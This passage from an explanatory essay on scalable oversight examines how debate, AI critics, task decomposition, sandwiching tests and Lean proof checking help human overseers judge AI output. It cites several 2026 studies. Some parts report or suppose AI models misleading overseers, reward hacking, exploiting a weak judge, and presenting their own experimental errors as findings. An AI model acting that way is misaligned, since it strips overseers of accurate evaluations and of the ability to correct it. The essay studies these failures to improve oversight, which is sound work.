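An AI's track record is also a weaker guide. An expert who is right 80% of the time should usually defer to an AI that is right on 950 of 1,000 questions, provided the AI's errors are spread evenly. But suppose all 50 errors fall among the 100 most important questions, because the AI is misleading its overseers there. The AI is then right on only half of those questions, and in only 20% of its disagreements with the expert about them, so the expert would be wrong to defer because of its overall record.

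So the stubbornness that reduces accuracy with an honest adviser could protect against a misleading one. The protection would be crude, since a stubborn overseer also rejects correct outputs and may still approve wrong ones that look familiar. Overseers would do better with evidence that is harder to fake than a convincing answer, which debate and AI critics are meant to supply.

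## Can debate, AI critics and formal proof make up for the overseer's limits?

An overseer who judges answers by how plausible they seem can reject a correct answer because it looks strange and accept a wrong one because it is well presented. To give overseers more evidence, researchers have tried having a second AI argue against the answer, having a critic list its flaws, splitting hard judgments into easier ones, and handing part of the checking to a program that is unaffected by presentation.

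### How debate works

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable AIs defend opposite answers to a question. They argue for several rounds, and then a judge picks the winner. If developers use debate for training, the winner gets the reward. The method relies on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. If that is true, the honest side should tend to win even when the judge couldn't have answered the question alone.

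Debate usefully removes the overseer's general threshold for accepting answers. A judge who must choose between two opposing answers can't be strict about both, because rejecting the right one means accepting the wrong one. The choice then depends only on how well the judge can tell the right answer from the wrong one and on any attachment the judge has to either.

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer, wrong half the time, and the judge questions it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates didn't help people answer hard reading questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) then gave the debaters a text that the judges couldn't see, and debate did better than consultancy. Khan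 and colleagues (2024) found that stronger AI debaters helped weaker judges in the same setting, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when there was no hidden text, debate had no consistent advantage over letting judges answer the question themselves.

According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), consultancy misled people partly because the consultant could withhold the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent can bring that evidence up. But judges who can't see the text have little reason to hold a firm view of their own, so the hidden-text experiments reveal little about stubborn overseers.

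### Judges who already had an answer

Two later experiments recorded judges' beliefs before the arguments started. In one, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 lay people judged claims about COVID-19, such as whether cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. Each judge answered before and after three rounds with GPT-4o, which acted either as two debaters or as one consultant. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

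Carro and colleagues asked online participants to judge questions about technologies that most people know little about, such as exascale computers and lab-grown embryo models. The judges had no expertise in these subjects, and Claude Opus 4.5 did the arguing. Among the 92 judges who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant instead, it went from 51% to 49%. The improvement with debate was statistically significant, but with so few judges, 58% is not clearly better than a coin toss.

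Both papers report enough to work out how often judges corrected a wrong answer and how often they gave up a right one:

| | Wrong before, right after | Right before, wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Technology claims, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Technology claims, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

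In both experiments, judges did better with debate than with consultancy because they abandoned far fewer right answers. Debate did not make them more likely to abandon wrong ones.

Debate compares even less well with a single adviser when the adviser is honest. When the COVID-19 consultant was right and the judge had started out wrong, the judge switched to the right answer in 62 of 83 sessions (75%). In debates, where one side argued for the truth and the other against it, only 45% of judges who started out wrong switched. Hearing a good case for their mistake probably led many of them to keep it. But when the single consultant was wrong, it talked judges out of a right answer in 71 of 140 sessions. Debate is therefore most useful when the overseer has reason to distrust the AI, and it may lead overseers to reject good advice when the AI is trustworthy.

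Judges who started out at least 70% sure were the most like stubborn experts. When they were wrong, debate corrected them only a third of the time, compared with 62% for judges who were less than 40% sure. A consultant corrected the confident judges 42% of the time, though the difference from debate could be chance.

When a consultant wrongly contradicted a judge's correct answer, judges with sceptical views about COVID-19 gave way in 25 of 64 sessions, compared with 46 of 76 for judges with mainstream views. The sceptics rejected a correct consultant only slightly more often (12 of 43 sessions, compared with 9 of 40). These results give some support to the idea that stubbornness protects an overseer from a misleading AI.

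None of these judges were specialists, whose confidence is usually better founded. Specialists might also have done badly because Carro and colleagues wrote the technology statements themselves and no subject expert checked them. For example, they treated it as true that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs". A tissue engineer could reasonably dispute that and would have been recorded as holding an erroneous belief.

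### Can debate help a judge who knows the subject?

Debate seems to help least when the judge already knows as much as the debaters. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had an AI critic argue about a proposed answer before a weaker AI judge graded it. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, the arguments helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the same holds for people, experts have little to gain from debate until AI surpasses them in their field.

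A judge can also know too little for debate to help. When Carro and colleagues repeated their debates with AI judges, the score of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Among larger models, GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance. Debate may work best when the gap between judge and debaters is moderate, but Carro and colleagues call this interpretation tentative because they didn't vary the gap directly.

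The gap in strength between AI systems and their overseers will probably widen. Engels and colleagues (2025), cited by Elasky and colleagues, compared four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but success in all four games declined as the gap grew.

Developers have tested debate and have begun to train models with it. According to Carro and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that debate training led to less *reward hacking* (earning reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring) than ordinary training on an AI's feedback. Wells and colleagues (2026) used a weaker AI to judge debates about mathematics. The debaters became more accurate but also learned to exploit the judge. Experiments with AI judges can't measure how often a human specialist would reject the debater who is right.

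### Critics that only find fault

An AI critic is simpler than a debate. It reads an output and lists the flaws it finds, and the human reads the output and the list before giving a verdict. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to critique text summaries in this way.

*Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) points out that such critiques correct only ratings that are too high, because they draw attention to what is wrong. This helps an overseer who misses errors, but an expert who already rejects a third of an unfamiliar method's correct outputs will find more reasons to do so in a list of possible flaws. The paper suggests training a second model on positive feedback and having the two models debate the summary.

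A critic may also have to counter an output that training has made more persuasive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) finds that a model trained with an imperfect reward based on human feedback learns to exploit evaluators' weaknesses and to persuade them even when it is wrong.

To check whether the imperfect reward was to blame, the researchers also trained the model on whether its answers were correct. The model gave more correct answers, but evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell. The number of wrong answers they accepted rose far less than after the original training. On questions about a text, the model had learned to give the right answer but not to explain it, so evaluators often said they were unsure. On programming tasks, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated.

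An AI trained only for correctness can thus look worse to an overseer than one trained to please, so someone who chose between them by approval could easily pick the less accurate one. Adding a critic wouldn't necessarily fix this, because a critic can fault a poor explanation as easily as a wrong answer.

### Splitting a task into checkable parts

Some answers are too long to judge as a whole but consist of steps that a person can check. An expert can check every step and reject the answer if any step seems wrong, but this procedure can reject many correct answers. An expert who wrongly doubts just 2% of sound steps, independently each time, has only a 36% chance of accepting a correct argument with 50 steps.

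It is better to have the AIs find the step they disagree about and ask the human about only that step. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), AI consultants work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify. This improved judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average, and by as much as 27.5% in some conditions. The expert who doubts 2% of sound steps would now wrongly reject a correct argument only 2% of the time, provided the AIs show the expert the right step. If both AIs miss an error, or both have a reason to hide it, they won't ask the expert about it.

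*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* distinguishes two ways a person's check of a claim can fail: the check itself may let a false claim through, or the person may carry it out wrongly. If the first happens at most 20% of the time and the second at most 10%, a false claim passes one check at most 30% of the time and three independent checks less than 3% of the time. But an expert who misunderstands a method will make the same mistake in all three, so repeating the check corrects for slips but not misconceptions. Each extra check also adds another chance of rejecting a true claim.

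### Sandwiching, and why it leaves out the expert

Researchers need to test whether these schemes work before AI surpasses everyone. *Sandwiching*, an idea of Ajeya Cotra's, places the AI between two groups of people. Non-experts who couldn't do the task alone supervise the AI using an oversight scheme, and experts who know the answers then score the result. The closer the non-experts come to the result the experts would have got, the better the scheme works.

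In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a very simple scheme in which non-experts questioned a chatbot. It worked imperfectly but surprisingly well on two sets of hard questions.

More elaborate help has been hard to justify since. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two follow-up studies with human judges. In the second, the researchers recruited more committed participants, let them search the internet freely and gave some of them a structured procedure. Neither study found an overall advantage over simply consulting the model. The model was already highly accurate, so people had to judge its mistakes well just to avoid making the result worse, as the doctors and tutors did.

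In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a user without software expertise works on a document with a strong model. An expert joins only after the document is finished, to score how well it matches what the user wanted.

All of these tests use experts' judgments as the answer key. If an expert wrongly rejects a correct answer, the test counts it as a failure of the non-expert or the scheme. With a key that is right 85% of the time on yes-or-no questions, even a perfect scheme would score 85%. Sandwiching also uses overseers who know they don't know the subject. Testing experts' false rejections would require experts as overseers and an answer key that doesn't depend on their opinion, such as those that now exist in mathematics.

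### What a proof checker settles

Lean, the language in which Kevin Buzzard asked for his counterexample, comes with a program that checks whether every step of a proof follows from the ones before. It applies the same rules whether the argument is familiar or bizarre. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains that proofs for human readers skip obvious steps, but a Lean proof must include all of them. Rewriting a proof this way used to take people years, but AI agents can now do it in days.

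In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, wrote that the paper felt "like something written by someone who's on psychedelics" (quoted in *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson, 2026). It cited irrelevant work, left much unclear and relied on a strange new construction that she called "alien craziness". A referee who had only the paper would have had good reason to reject it. But the proof has a Lean certificate, so its strangeness is no longer evidence against it.

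Scott Aaronson soon relied on such a certificate himself. In November a company announced that an AI had proved a conjecture about polynomials that he and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he writes that although he hasn't yet understood the proof, he believes it because it has a Lean certificate and human experts have gone over it.

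Formal checking also catches problems that experts miss. The classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, rests on about 15,000 pages by some 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, turned the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Most of the problems they found in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints, but 34 were noteworthy. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that the most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which the formal proof takes a different route. The classification itself held up, though specialists had overlooked gaps in its proof.

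Lean also rejects correct ideas if the proof is missing a step. This does much less damage than an expert's false rejection, because the AI can see where the proof failed, fill the gap and try again, and it has no reason to abandon the method. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) expect AIs to check their reasoning against Lean constantly as they work.

### What people still have to judge

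A proof checker confirms that a formal statement follows from its definitions and assumptions, but it can't confirm that the statement matches what the mathematician meant. In Lean, for instance, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a formula copied from a paper can mean something different there. Avigad and colleagues found that many of the formal statements in OpenAI's release differed from the accompanying text in subtle or significant ways. OpenAI has since retracted some of the results.

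Someone who knows the subject therefore still has to compare the two statements. This is much less work than reading the proof, and it doesn't depend on whether the proof looks sensible. But the comparison relies on the definitions, which can be long and easy to get wrong.

Experts also have to say what a theorem implies. After the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture was proved, a computer science professor wrongly told 137,000 followers that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. The proof was sound, but the theorem rules out only one kind of quantum speed-up, which Aaronson and most of his colleagues had never expected to exist. It has no bearing on the best-known quantum algorithm, which factors numbers.

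A proof checker also can't be used to determine whether a proof is worth having. Avigad and colleagues think the 13 million lines of code in which Claude verified Fermat's Last Theorem probably have little lasting value, because the theorem wasn't in doubt and few people will use the code. Mathematicians want proofs they can learn from and build on, so a referee may reject a paper for being unreadable without doubting that it is correct.

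### Work that nobody can formalise

Most professional work has no formal statement to check. Epoch AI grades models by hand on tasks its own staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the two leading models met 65% of the criteria on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it. In November, Epoch tested six models, including two newer ones, and none met its standard for employees, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a follow-up by Hong (2026).

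Some of these rejections were clearly right. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Anyone could confirm the mistake by checking the settings.

Other rejections depend more on taste. Claude Fable 5.1 drew a cluttered chart where Epoch's designer drew a clean one. Most people would probably agree with Epoch, but no test could prove that a reader who preferred the fuller chart was wrong. If Epoch's graders sometimes marked down good work because it wasn't how Epoch does things, we couldn't tell from the scores.

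People who grade AI work by hand can still recognize improvement. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Graders who were unwilling to approve AI work wouldn't have removed the task.

### Designing oversight around these findings

Developers should measure false rejections and false acceptances separately. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges were ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Only the separate counts show that debate helped judges keep right answers but did no more than consultancy to correct wrong ones. A developer whose main problem is experts who reject good work would need a remedy other than debate.

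To measure these rates, developers have to test overseers on items whose answers the developers already know. The proofs of autumn 2026 suit this test because many are correct but strange. Mathematicians could grade them alongside retracted proofs and proofs with planted errors, without seeing the Lean certificates. About 200 correct items would be enough to estimate a false rejection rate of 15% to within five percentage points. The items should include both familiar and unfamiliar methods, since an expert's error rate on one may be a poor guide to their error rate on the other. Results from mathematics may not apply to medicine or business, where developers would have to use cases whose outcomes later became clear.

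Overseers should also differ from one another, because people with the same training tend to share blind spots. Carro and colleagues found some evidence for this in panels of seven AI judges. When all seven were copies of one model, discussion led judges in the minority to abandon a right answer more often than a wrong one (16.5% against 8.6%). When the panel mixed several models and personas, the pattern reversed (11.1% against 27.8%). The panels didn't mix levels of expertise, so a panel of specialists, generalists and novices would need separate testing. It would make sense for its members to vote before they talk, because among human judges, discussion after a debate added nothing to accuracy, while combining three independent votes raised it from 43% before the debate to 63% after.

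If the specialists on such a panel reject an output that the generalists accept, the developer can ask the AI for evidence that is easier to check, as Buzzard did, or for the single step the verdict depends on. The developer needn't settle disagreements by majority vote.

Finally, developers should record the overseer's verdict before and after each debate or critique. Without the first verdicts, nobody could have told whether the judges in these experiments were learning from the debates or already knew the answers. However, some research on the order of advice suggests that asking for a first verdict may make people more attached to it. Developers could check for this by not asking for one on a random share of items, then comparing the final verdicts on those items with the rest.
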